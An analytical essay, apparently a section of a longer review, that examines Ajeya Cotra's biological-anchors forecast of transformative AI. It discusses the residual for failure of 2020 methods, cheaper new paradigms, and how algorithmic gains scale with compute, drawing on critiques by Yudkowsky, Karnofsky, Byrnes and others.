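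A millionfold cap counts all of that improvement as progress within the medium-horizon method, but a thousandfold cap excludes the last 440-fold, which the forecast can then include only by giving more weight to an anchor that requires less compute. The ImageNet data can be used to estimate a rate of improvement but not a ceiling, since they cover only seven years and a 44-fold gain. Of Cotra's sources, only the mixed-integer series has a measured gain large enough to test caps of this size, and its 700,000-fold improvement exceeds even the cap she gave the evolution anchor.

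## The possibility that 2020 methods fail

Halving a compute requirement only helps if the method works with some amount of compute. Cotra gave a 20% probability to long-horizon training not being enough. She assigned 10% to the evolution anchor and 10% to the residual, which is the chance that the requirement is larger than any anchor's estimate.

Until about the middle of the century, it hardly matters whether a doubt is assigned to the evolution anchor or to the residual. On Cotra's assumptions, 1% of the largest economy's GDP would be around $500 billion in 2050 and would buy about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Fifteen halvings would have lowered the evolution anchor's median to about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, still four orders of magnitude more than that budget could buy. By 2100 the choice matters. If computation gets as cheap as the model allows, at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a budget of some $2 trillion buys 2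 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor's median has by then reached its floor of 10³⁶ FLOP, so a run that meets the anchor's requirement has roughly even odds of being affordable, while one that meets a requirement in the residual still has no chance.

### Limited optimisation and low estimates

Cotra described two ways in which the long-horizon estimate could be too low. One is that optimisation might fail. Gradient descent can get stuck in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the parameters makes the model worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. There might be astronomically many bad local minima for every transformative model. Gradient descent, and any alternative that researchers could design in a few years, would then almost always end in one of them and miss the networks capable of transformative work.

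The other possibility is that training works but the figures are too small. The model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the brain, or the brain might be much more powerful than Cotra estimates. Training might also take orders of magnitude more than ten samples per parameter.

These two failures have different remedies. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, a developer needs between six and seven extra doublings of effective compute. In the 2030s, Cotra's three trends together supply about 1.4 doublings a year, so the delay is about five years. After the early 2050s, when algorithms have stopped improving and spending grows only as fast as GDP, the delay is about 15 years. In both periods, more computation eventually solves the problem. But if gradient descent cannot find the model, none of the three trends helps, and the developer has to wait for someone to invent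 a different search method.

Cotra's distribution has only one axis, so a limit on optimisation and an underestimate of the compute needed both appear on it as more FLOP, although only the first is a claim about the paradigm. This is not strictly wrong, because with enough computation developers could give up on gradient descent and test every possible network. But a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, each restricted to two values, has 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁴ possible settings, a number about 90 trillion digits long. Entering that as a compute requirement makes a method that cannot work look like one that only needs much more compute.

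The division between the evolution anchor and the residual does not separate the two claims either. The evolution anchor allows for larger models, steeper data needs and longer horizons, which are all quantities, but it also allows for gradient descent failing and something closer to natural selection working. Half of its distribution lies above the median of 10⁴¹ FLOP, so it even includes some requirements larger than evolution's own computation. Cotra intended this because she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue for such requirements. The probability of needing more computation than evolution used is therefore closer to 15% than to 10%, and the distribution does not show how much of that is doubt about gradient descent.

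In the interview with Filan, Cotra explained why she preferred one broad distribution. Some people she talked to thought that a computer as powerful as the brain was already cheap, so advanced AI could arrive any day. Others tended to think that deep learning could not get there and guessed that advanced AI would take something like 70 years. She considered this split artificial, given how little anyone knew. Her estimates filled the gap by showing that training advanced AI could cost far more than running one brain-sized computer and still be possible without waiting many decades.

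This reply works well for someone who had never considered the compute requirements in between, but less well for someone with a specific reason to doubt gradient descent. If that person is right, the requirement is far beyond any budget, rather than 10³⁵ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and if they are wrong, the ordinary estimates apply. A distribution with two peaks expresses this belief naturally. Forecasters are still split in this way. Astral Codex Ten describes current forecasts of artificial general intelligence as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming from those who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless.

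### The argument for 10%

Cotra set the residual by estimating how likely it was that no anchor would work out in any form, even if developers had all the data and training environments they needed. Her estimate was about 10%. She thought 25% could be defensible but did not see how someone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing relevant arguments.

Her main evidence was that machine learning had already made progress on abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. Developers had made this progress with vastly less computation than evolution used, for example in training AlphaStar.

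The comparison does show that evolution takes a great deal of compute to produce those abilities. But the abilities that existed in 2020 were the ones that gradient descent could produce with little compute, so they are a poor sample of the abilities still missing. Cotra considered the most important missing ability to be learning new skills as efficiently as a person does. The fact that gradient descent can produce an image classifier with little compute is little evidence of whether it can produce that ability.

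The further reductions in computation that Cotra expected from smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness are plausible, but the evolution anchor includes only the computation in nervous systems and omits the large amount needed to simulate the animals' environments. Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the agents in them, which makes sense for an agent the size of a human brain. But the average ancestor in the anchor is a worm whose nervous system performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. Updating a thousand numbers ten times a second would take as much computation, and a thousand numbers could describe very little of a habitat. When she estimated the residual, Cotra assumed that suitable environments were available, which set this difficulty aside. The omission is still a reason not to treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as a generous estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution.

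Her remaining argument is based on the size of the budget. A run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 18 orders of magnitude larger than AlphaStar's. It could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends require. Most experts had never considered what such a run might do, so she doubted that even specialists could confidently rule out success. A researcher who was very pessimistic about machine learning in practice could still accept the evolution anchor, because nobody could pay for a run that large.

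An expert's inability to rule out success at 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reason not to put the residual at 90%, but it doesn't bring the figure down to 10%, because the same expert cannot rule out failure either. The figure should be lower because evolution produced human intelligence with roughly this much neural computation. That is direct evidence about natural selection in a real environment, and it applies to 2020 methods only to the extent that they can match natural selection. Shah doubted that training neural networks in a simulated world would clearly succeed even at this scale.

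Cotra's defence of the long-horizon anchor addresses optimisation more directly. She argued that simple variants of gradient descent had already produced many useful behaviours, including language modelling, which seemed an important part of many transformative tasks. The models could not yet learn new skills quickly, but they might just have been too small. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples, but in her assessment these were mostly tasks that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. She estimated that it would cost $200 million to build a model that picks up new video games as fast as a person does, which would explain why nobody had built one.

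That explanation is reasonable, but a limit on optimisation predicts the same absence. Her comparison with animals does too. It implies that the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what she saw. But there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee, so it is hard to say what would have been inconsistent.

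Cotra had a fairly strong case that her numbers were not all far too small and a weaker one that gradient descent would work. Someone who believed in 2020 that gradient descent would never find an efficient learner could have put the residual at 50% without denying any of the evidence she cited. But they would have needed a specific reason to expect it to stall, since it had succeeded more and more widely. Without such a reason, a residual of roughly 10% to 25% looks sensible, though this is a judgement, not a calculation.

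### How the residual enters the calculation

For any year, the model's probability is a weighted sum:

P(affordable by year t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + … + w₆p₆(t) + r × 0

Each w is an anchor's weight, and each p is the chance that the training run would be affordable by year t if that anchor is right. The residual r is multiplied by zero because Cotra assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if no anchor is right. She called the assumption "somewhat conservative".

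Cotra's graph of the 2020 requirement has a seventh hump, to the right of the evolution anchor, which is an arbitrary "dummy distribution." It is not an estimate of how much computation would be needed if the anchors fail, which she had no way to make. She added it because her plotting software rescales every graph to a total area of one, and without it the six anchors would have appeared to account for all the probability. The hump's location is "completely irrelevant" to the dates, so moving it ten orders of magnitude in either direction would change only the graph.

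The weighted sum assumes that one of the anchors is right, but estimates can be combined in other ways. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post about a review that David Roodman wrote in April 2020, reports that his main criticism concerned the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The discussion there mentions the standard Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions that describe the same quantity. The result is a single normal distribution whose mean lies closer to that of the more precise one. Applied to the anchors, this rule would give one fairly narrow estimate instead of a spread across 22 orders of magnitude. It would also leave no room for a residual, because the possibility that none of these methods works is not a measurement that can be averaged with the others. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously needs something like Cotra's sum.

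### Changing the 10%

If the anchors keep their relative weights, raising the residual from 10% to 25% multiplies every probability by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. In the table below, the 10% row takes its figures for 2030, 2052 and 2100 from Epoch AI's summary of the model's output, and its 2036 figure from *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique that compares several forecasts.

| Residual | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2052 | By 2100 |
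|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 20% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 8% | 18% | 50% | 78% |
| 25% | 7% | 15% | 42% | 65% |
| 50% | 4% | 10% | 28% | 43% |

A residual of 25% moves the year in which the probability reaches 10% only slightly, from 2031 to about 2032. The median moves much further, because the original curve has to reach 60% before the adjusted one reaches 50%. The slope of the curve on either side of 2052 suggests that this happens between the late 2050s and the late 2060s. With a residual above about 42%, the forecast does not reach 50% this century.

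Other inputs matter more in the short run. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's estimates for 2036 as 2% (conservative) and 45% (aggressive), a much wider range than any row of the table would produce.

Doubts about 2020 methods can also affect the forecast more through the anchors than through the residual. Cotra could see how someone might put the chance that long-horizon training or anything needing less compute would work at about a third, instead of 80%. If the removed probability goes to the evolution anchor and the residual, the forecast for 2052 falls from 50% to roughly 21%, ignoring the evolution anchor's small contribution by that date. She regarded both this position and a 25% residual as defensible, but this position lowers the 2052 figure by more than three times as much as the 25% residual does.

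### Eighty years without a breakthrough

Multiplying the residual by zero assumes that nobody finds a workable replacement for 2020 methods in the eighty years to 2100, which is a strong assumption if the problem lies with optimisation. In 2020, artificial intelligence had been a named field for only 64 years, and researchers had already moved from hand-written rules to trained networks. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the model understates the later probabilities, because researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI by then other than scaling up 2020 methods.

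The forecasting spreadsheet does allow for a breakthrough. It takes separate values of the residual for 2025 and 2100, which are 10% and 3% in the copy adapted for the tournament comparison. Hadshar changed only the inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms, so both values are presumably Cotra's. If so, the calculation is less strict than her written description of it, because breakthroughs remove seven of the ten percentage points by 2100.

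This changes the sensitivity considerably. Suppose the published probabilities already include the decline, the decline is linear, and a larger residual would shrink by the same proportion. A residual that starts at 25% then gives a 44% probability of transformative AI by 2052 and 74% by 2100, instead of 42% and 65%. One that starts at 50% gives 34% and 68%, so the probability does pass 50% this century. Whether a sceptic about 2020 methods should expect transformative AI before 2100 depends heavily on how likely they think a breakthrough is, and Cotra's sources on steady progress contain no rate for breakthroughs.

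The spreadsheet also assumes that a method nobody had thought of in 2020 would have the same spread of compute requirements as the methods it replaces. As the residual shrinks, the spreadsheet moves that probability to the six anchors in proportion to their existing weights, with a third going to the medium-horizon network and a ninth to the evolution anchor. A breakthrough can therefore make transformative AI possible in this calculation, but it cannot reduce the compute required below what the anchors already allow.

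## New methods that would make transformative AI cheaper

Researchers could also find a way to train a transformative model with far less computation than any anchor predicts. If they found a method in 2035 that needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could pay for the training run immediately, however expensive it would have been with the methods of 2020. Cotra's calculation has no separate term for a discovery that makes a feasible training run cheap. Such a discovery isn't steady refinement, and it doesn't meet her definition of a breakthrough, which covers only runs that were impossible before.

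Her broad reading of the anchors partly accounts for new methods, since it includes any method within an anchor's range of computation. For methods that need less computation than that, or that are developed more than a few years after 2020, she relied on an argument about how to interpret the dates.

### Why the dates could be upper bounds

Cotra did not think that a single huge training run was the likeliest route to transformative AI. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's earlier review of the report, she thought a broad transition like the Industrial Revolution, involving many technologies, might be more probable. Her argument that the single run still limits how late transformative AI could arrive has three premises:

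- Training one very large model would produce transformative AI, given enough computation.
- The model correctly estimates the probability that this much computation is affordable by each year.
- Once developers can afford this route, somebody will take it or a cheaper one.

If all three are true, transformative AI arrives no later than the year in which the big training run becomes affordable, so the true probability that it arrives by any given year is at least as high as the model's. Cotra applied this reasoning both to a gradual transition and to a single system built in a paradigm that does not descend from modern machine learning. The argument works without any knowledge of the new paradigm, but for the same reason it can't be used to estimate how much earlier transformative AI would arrive.

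Cotra stated the first premise as a condition. She based it on the theoretical feasibility of local search (improving a model through many small changes, as gradient descent does). In *Biological anchors external review*, Jennifer Lin questions whether even the evolution anchor provides a bound. Nobody knows how to specify a set of possible architectures that contains a transformative one and that developers could search efficiently. Natural selection worked on a set of genomes that turned out to include those of humans, but a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still have to choose what to search. Lin's point mostly affects the forecast towards the end of the century, when the evolution anchor starts to matter.

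### Why Cotra treated them as central estimates

The third premise is also doubtful, because affording a training run is not the same as completing it. Let A be the year in which the computation becomes affordable, B the year in which the big-model route actually produces transformative AI, and T the year in which it arrives by any route. Then

A ≤ B and T ≤ B

The model estimates A, and neither inequality determines whether A comes before or after T. If developers finish the run soon after they can afford it, A is close to an upper bound on T. If they need another twenty years to collect data and build training environments, A could easily be too early as an estimate of T.

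Cotra thought the model would overestimate the probability of transformative AI around 2025, because even if the computation were affordable, a few years would leave little time to assemble datasets, test the system's robustness and comply with regulations. She expected it to underestimate the probability by 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path". She judged that the errors roughly cancelled between those dates and treated the result as a central estimate.

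Some of Cotra's technical advisers were still fairly confident that the probabilities were too low, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors with low compute requirements. She acknowledged that she was "mentally running together" many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately.

Her central estimate offsets the chance of a cheaper paradigm against the time it takes to build training environments, without giving a size for either, although the two have little to do with each other. Someone who learns that suitable environments are easy to build should therefore expect transformative AI sooner, but can't tell from the forecast how much sooner.

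### Yudkowsky's directional objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought Cotra should have moved the dates earlier. In 2021 he published an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy in which he rejected the whole method of forecasting from biology. One of his reasons, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, was that many people would be working hard to discover new paradigms, and would probably find one before the 2050s if the existing paradigm couldn't produce transformative AI until then. If deep learning was still the leading method when transformative AI arrived, Yudkowsky expected the arrival to be before 2030.

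So either deep learning succeeds quickly, or a different method succeeds while deep learning is still too expensive. Either way, the date falls before 2050. The objection uses the same logic as the upper-bound argument, but Yudkowsky took that logic much further than Cotra did.

He also doubted that building bigger models would lead to transformative AI at all. He suspected that if developers scaled the GPT architecture up to the size of a human brain and trained it with the techniques of the time, its performance would level off not far above GPT-3's. This is hard to reconcile with the directional objection. If deep learning cannot reach transformative AI with any affordable amount of computation, the 2050s are not an upper bound, because finding a replacement could take longer than that.

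Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. In the dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy asks him to choose between the two criticisms, and he concedes that the request is partly fair. He then says that the biological estimate provides very little information about when transformative AI will arrive and, separately, that his own understanding of AI suggests the forecast's dates are too late. These claims are consistent, but the second depends on how quickly he expects researchers to find new paradigms. He gave no rate for that, so a reader who doesn't share his expectation has little reason to adopt his dates.

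### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepted much of the criticism. He thought it very unlikely that developers would reach transformative AI through one brute-force run. He expected narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and data, and gradually become broader, until some combination of them could automate enough scientific work. He also wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could remove the need for massive trial and error. Cotra's model essentially leaves out this possibility.

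He compared the forecast with a climate model, which combines best guesses for all the major influences on temperature. Cotra's model omits influences that are already known and almost certain to matter, so it cannot pinpoint a year. Karnofsky used it to decide which probabilities would be hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's model |
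|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% | 18% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | above 50% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% | 78% |

His probabilities for 2060 and 2100 are lower than the model's, even though treating the model's date as an upper bound should make them higher. He counted the possibility of big algorithmic breakthroughs in favour of transformative AI by 2060, but he also thought that such a dramatic prediction carried a burden of proof. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but here he reduced it to 50%. His caution lowered his probabilities by more than the upper-bound argument raised them.

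Karnofsky also disputed how soon a new paradigm was likely. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a serious contender for most of the field's history. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because research was progressing more slowly. He thought it was wrong to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, and he saw no particular reason to expect one to produce transformative AI within fifteen years.

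Ten years without a replacement is weak evidence about the rate of replacement. If the chance of a new paradigm were 5% a year, a decade would pass without one about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance were 1% a year. The record is still a reason not to share Yudkowsky's confidence.

Karnofsky's explanation for the earlier changes partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. If researchers switch paradigms when progress is slow, they are most likely to switch if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce transformative AI. A new paradigm would then be most likely in the cases where it would bring the date forward the most.

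### A brain-like algorithm for under $10 million

Neither of them described what a cheaper paradigm would cost. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, did so in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He made four assumptions, which he did not entirely believe himself:

- Human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and not just a new architecture for one.
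- People could understand it, but nobody does yet.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, before any other approach succeeds.

Byrnes argued that training might then cost less than $10 million. He started from the lifetime anchor's unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $10 million in 2019, and rejected the thousandfold increase that Cotra had added. Cotra had based the increase partly on the data needs of existing models, but Byrnes argued that these don't show how much data an algorithm would need if it learned the way a brain does.

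Another reason was that human technology tends to be less efficient than biology. According to Cotra, a brief investigation by Christiano found that human-made artefacts typically took three to five orders of magnitude more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thought that using this comparison counted the inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already translates neural activity into computer operations. On his assumptions about hardware, a computer running at that rate would use about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much power as a brain. Adding another factor of a thousand for human inefficiency would make the computer ten million times less efficient than a brain.

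He expected the computation to be lower than the brain's, at least after a few years of optimisation, because someone who understood the brain's algorithm could write it for a computer without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a ring of thirty neurons might produce a regular wave of activity that a programmer could replace with a single line of code for a sine function.

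Byrnes then guessed that turning the insight into a working industry would take three to six years. Deep learning took seven years to go from AlexNet (2012) to GPT-2 (2019), a language model with over a billion parameters. A new type of algorithm could reuse much of the money, expertise and equipment from that period. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so a run ten times larger on similar hardware would take 140 days if the new algorithm could be divided among chips as well as AlphaStar's. He considered it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that getting from the insight to transformative AI would take less than ten years.

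The argument about cost is fairly convincing if one accepts its assumptions, especially that the algorithm differs from a neural network and still learns as efficiently as a person. But it is weak as a forecast because it includes no estimate of when the insight will come. If the algorithm needs only $10 million of computation, cheaper chips and larger budgets hardly affect the date. Researchers could have the insight in 2030 or 2090, and a compute-based forecast offers no way to tell which.

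### What companies could already have built

Byrnes's scenario also conflicts with Cotra's "efficient markets" argument for assigning less probability to low compute requirements. Many companies could have spent between $30 million and $1 billion on a transformative model. If that had been enough, she expected that AI would, at the very least, already be having a massive economic impact.

Cotra turned this into a rule for adjusting each anchor's distribution. She set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to approximately zero and left requirements above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Between those limits, the share of the original probability that she kept rose steadily with the exponent:

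share kept = (log₁₀ C − 23) / 4

Here C is the required computation. A requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP keeps a quarter of its original probability, and one of 10²⁶ keeps three quarters. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon network's, but less than 5% of any other. Cotra rescaled what remained and considered the loss when she chose the weights, which is partly why the lifetime anchor received only 5%.

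She had a related objection to such low requirements. If training a transformative model were already affordable, the annual value added by AI could jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. She didn't think markets were always efficient or technology always advanced gradually, but she would still have expected more economic impact beforehand.

Byrnes replied that companies cannot use an algorithm that does not exist yet. Their failure to build a transformative model by 2020 is good evidence about the methods they had, but no evidence about how much computation an undiscovered method would need. This does not strictly refute Cotra's adjustment, because she was estimating the computation needed with 2020 methods, which do not include algorithms discovered later.

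Her definition of 2020 methods includes some that needed a few more years of research, and the adjustment is harder to justify for those. The adjustment affects the lifetime anchor most, and one version of that anchor depends on a 650-fold cut in data. No company could have used that cut before someone worked out how to achieve it.

Cotra could have answered that companies would have paid for the research too, since a few years of work leading to a $10 million transformative model would be an extremely good investment. This argument is evidence against an algorithm that was easy to find, although investors can't tell in advance which of many research projects will succeed. It is much weaker evidence against an algorithm that takes twenty years of neuroscience to discover.

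The adjustment also affects later years, because the forecast applies the steady halving to the distribution that remains. Cotra noted that incremental progress could eventually bring some requirements below 10²³ FLOP. Even so, the lifetime anchor's median never falls below 10²⁶ FLOP, and Byrnes's algorithm would need at most a hundredth of that.

### Two kinds of breakthrough

Cotra's calculation therefore includes a breakthrough only if 2020 methods fail, in which case transformative AI can't arrive without one. The decline in the residual in Hadshar's copy of the spreadsheet is equivalent to a 1.6% chance each year of finding the missing method. If 2020 methods work, a breakthrough could only bring the date forward, and the calculation leaves out that effect.

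A forecaster in 2020 could have added one with a simple formula:

P(transformative AI by year t) = 1 − [1 − m(t)] × (1 − h)^(t − 2020)

Here m(t) is the probability from Cotra's model, and h is the yearly chance that researchers find a method cheap enough to use immediately. The formula treats the two routes as independent and leaves out delays after the computation becomes affordable.

| Yearly chance of a cheap new method | By 2036 | By 2052 | By 2100 | Approximate median year |
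|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Cotra's model) | 18% | 50% | 78% | 2052 |
| 0.5% | 24% | 57% | 85% | 2048 |
| 1% | 30% | 64% | 90% | 2045 |
| 1.6% | 37% | 70% | 94% | 2042 |

The last row uses the rate implied by the spreadsheet, which is probably too high here, because a new method that needs very little compute should be harder to find than one that merely works. But even a rate of 1% a year raises the probability for 2052 by 14 percentage points, whereas increasing the residual from 10% to 25% lowers it by about eight. For Cotra's central estimate to be right at a rate of 1%, delays in data, environments and regulation would have to cancel those 14 points. Her spreadsheet lets users change the residual and get a new date, but it has no cell for h.

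## When a new method can be expressed as a saving in computation

Cotra's forecast can treat an improvement in method as part of the steady halving, or as the discovery developers would need if 2020 methods fail. Deciding which it is requires comparing the new method with the old one, usually by the compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation the old method needs to reach some result divided by the computation the new method needs to reach the same result. If the old method takes 10²² FLOP and the new one takes 10²¹, the gain is 10. EfficientNet's gain over AlexNet was 44.

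Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, distinguish a multiplier, which is one number measured at one level of performance, from a function, which gives the gain at every amount of computation. Experiments usually produce multipliers, but a forecast about training runs of 10³⁴ FLOP needs the function, because nobody can measure the gain at that scale.

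A gain describes a whole training recipe better than it describes one component. Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements to a language model together saved less computation than multiplying their separate savings would predict. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the original Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed.

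### Constant, growing and undefined gains

Some of a language model's error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called reducible error, usually falls in a regular way as training computation rises, and a formula fitted to this trend is called a scaling law. Suppose the reducible error is A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training computation. The larger the exponent (a or b), the faster the error falls. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times more computation removes about a fifth of the reducible error.

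If the old method reaches some level of error with C₁ FLOP and the new one reaches it with C₂, then

A·C₁^(−a) = B·C₂^(−b)

Solving for C₁ and dividing by C₂ gives the gain:

C₁/C₂ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C₂^(b/a − 1)

When the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger than a, the gain grows with computation. Gundlach and colleagues write the same relationship in terms of the old method's computation, C₁, which changes the exponent to 1 − a/b.

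The formula does not cover an old method whose error levels off. If the target is below that level, the old method cannot reach it with any amount of computation, so the gain has no finite value.

The table compares a new method, which has an exponent of 0.1, to three hypothetical old ones. The parallel method has the same exponent but always needs ten times as much computation. The slower method has an exponent of 0.08, so b/a is 1.25, and it matches the new method at 10¹⁷ FLOP. The levelling method also matches the new method at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but a fifth of its error at that point is permanent, and the rest falls with an exponent of 0.08.

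| Computation used by the new method (FLOP) | Reducible error remaining | Gain over the parallel method | Gain over the slower method | Gain over the levelling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 100% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 40% | 10 | 10 | 3,800 |
| 10²³ | 25% | 10 | 32 | 840 million |
| 10²⁵ | 16% | 10 | 100 | no finite gain |

The new method's advantage over the slower one grows tenfold each time computation increases by a factor of 10,000. The slower method would need 10²⁷ FLOP to match what the new one does with 10²⁵. Below 10¹⁷ FLOP, the new method is less efficient. At 10¹³ FLOP it needs ten times as much computation as the slower one, so researchers with small computers would have good reason to reject it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements of this type can look modest in small experiments. A shortage of computation can therefore stop researchers from discovering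 a better method as well as from using it.

In the last column, the gain is very large even before it becomes undefined. The method that levels off would need about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP to match a run of 10²³ FLOP. For a developer with a realistic budget, it is no more useful at that point than a method that could never match the run.

### What a halving time can represent

In any given year, Cotra's calculation divides every requirement within an anchor by the same factor, which is correct only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose researchers discover the new method in the table and measure its tenfold gain over the slower one at 10²¹ FLOP. If they treat the gain as constant, the medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10³³. If both power laws hold up to that level, the gain there is about 3,000 and the requirement falls to 10³¹. A power law extended over ten unmeasured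 orders of magnitude doesn't deserve much trust, but a forecaster who relies on a measurement from a small experiment could clearly be wrong by a large factor.

Cotra's caps somewhat resemble a gain that grows with the old method's computation. She allowed a 100-fold improvement for the short-horizon network, with a median of 10³¹ FLOP, and a 100,000-fold improvement for evolution, with a median of 10⁴¹. A gain proportional to the old method's computation to the power of 0.3 would increase by the same factor between those medians. Cotra chose the pattern for a different reason, that wasteful methods leave more to improve. Each anchor also has a single cap, although its distribution covers many orders of magnitude.

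Timing is also a problem, because a gain that grows with scale produces larger savings as developers use more computation, even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that pace, the gain over the slower method in the table would grow by a factor of 1.42 a year, doubling about every two years. A forecaster who compared each year's largest model with the old method would find a trend very similar to Cotra's after a single invention, but would find no progress if the comparison were with the new method.

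This apparent progress would stop if developers stopped enlarging their training runs, whereas Cotra's halving continues at the same pace whatever developers spend, until it reaches the cap. Hernandez and Brown avoided the problem by holding the result fixed at AlexNet's accuracy, but this meant they measured the gain only at that level and could not tell how it changed with scale.

Cotra's residual suits an old method that levels off short of transformative AI. No finite amount of computation would be enough, so halving the requirement changes nothing, and a probability of zero is correct until someone finds a replacement. The residual also includes very large finite requirements, such as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, for which zero is only a good approximation. A saving that grows fits neither part of her calculation. The old method would work with enough computation, so it does not belong in the residual,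 but no single halving time describes the saving.

### Fifty times the computation

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy, tested the halving time by applying it to past progress. If better algorithms had halved compute requirements every two to three years, fifteen years of progress would have cut them by a factor of roughly fifty. The techniques of 2006 should therefore be able to reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation. On the same assumption, a language model that used nothing invented after 2017 should match GPT-2 with about twice the computation, and a program limited to 2006 techniques should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo.

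Yudkowsky found all this implausible. In 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways to train networks with several layers. Making a network wider helped little, and making it much deeper did not work. The 2007 winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models. There was then no standard way to turn much more computation into a better result, such as by training one larger model. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character insists that its model fits the past well, but Yudkowsky left the character's explanation blank because he could not predict what it would be.

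His argument assumes that the halving time applies to each result separately, that the comparison holds the older techniques fixed, and that those techniques really would fail with fifty times the computation. Cotra, replying under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, disputed the second assumption because her definition allows a few years of further work. She thought a team about as large as AlphaGo's could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's level several years early with significantly more, but she was not sure of the ratios.

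This largely answers the GPT-2 example, because a team that started in 2017 would have had until at least 2019 to invent whatever it was missing. It is a much weaker answer over fifteen years, because a team that started in 2006 would have had to invent most of the deep learning of 2021 by 2011, a year before AlexNet.

Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would also call the halving time an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. The faster gains that Hernandez and Brown found in machine translation support the idea that progress varies by task. But an average only makes sense if every task has a finite gain. If no amount of computation would have been enough to do a task with the old method, that task has no number to put into the average.

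Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Experiments with old and new software suggested to him that hardware had driven more of the progress, especially if one credits hardware with the software it made possible. This casts doubt on the idea that new paradigms arrive independently of computation. If researchers tend to find them once they have enough computation to experiment with, a forecast based on computation can be useful even though the techniques of 2006 would have failed.

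Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, was not persuaded. She argued that more research labour makes algorithms improve faster, so a constant amount of labour still produces new algorithms, which a forecaster still has to predict. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search technique in traditional chess programs, could match AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable advantage in computation. She also asked whether support vector machines, which were popular before deep learning, could match modern image classifiers on the same training data, and whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3. If the answer is no in each case, these old methods level off, and the objection is right about them.

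Mark Xu, another commenter, broadly accepted that algorithms level off. In Xu's model, each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and returns diminish steeply beyond it. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only modestly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped, and Xu counted most of the resulting progress as hardware progress.

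Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between computation and performance would persist across very different algorithms. Even if it does, Xu's model changes what the 2020 requirement means. If each method in a series levels off just as the next begins to work, the best result available with each amount of computation might still follow a smooth curve, and a forecaster could extend that curve to transformative AI. The forecaster would then be predicting that suitable new methods will keep appearing when they are needed, rather than estimating the computation needed to train with 2020 methods, which might have levelled off long before. Cotra's neural-network anchors instead extend the scaling of existing networks to a brain-sized model, so Xu's argument does not support them directly.

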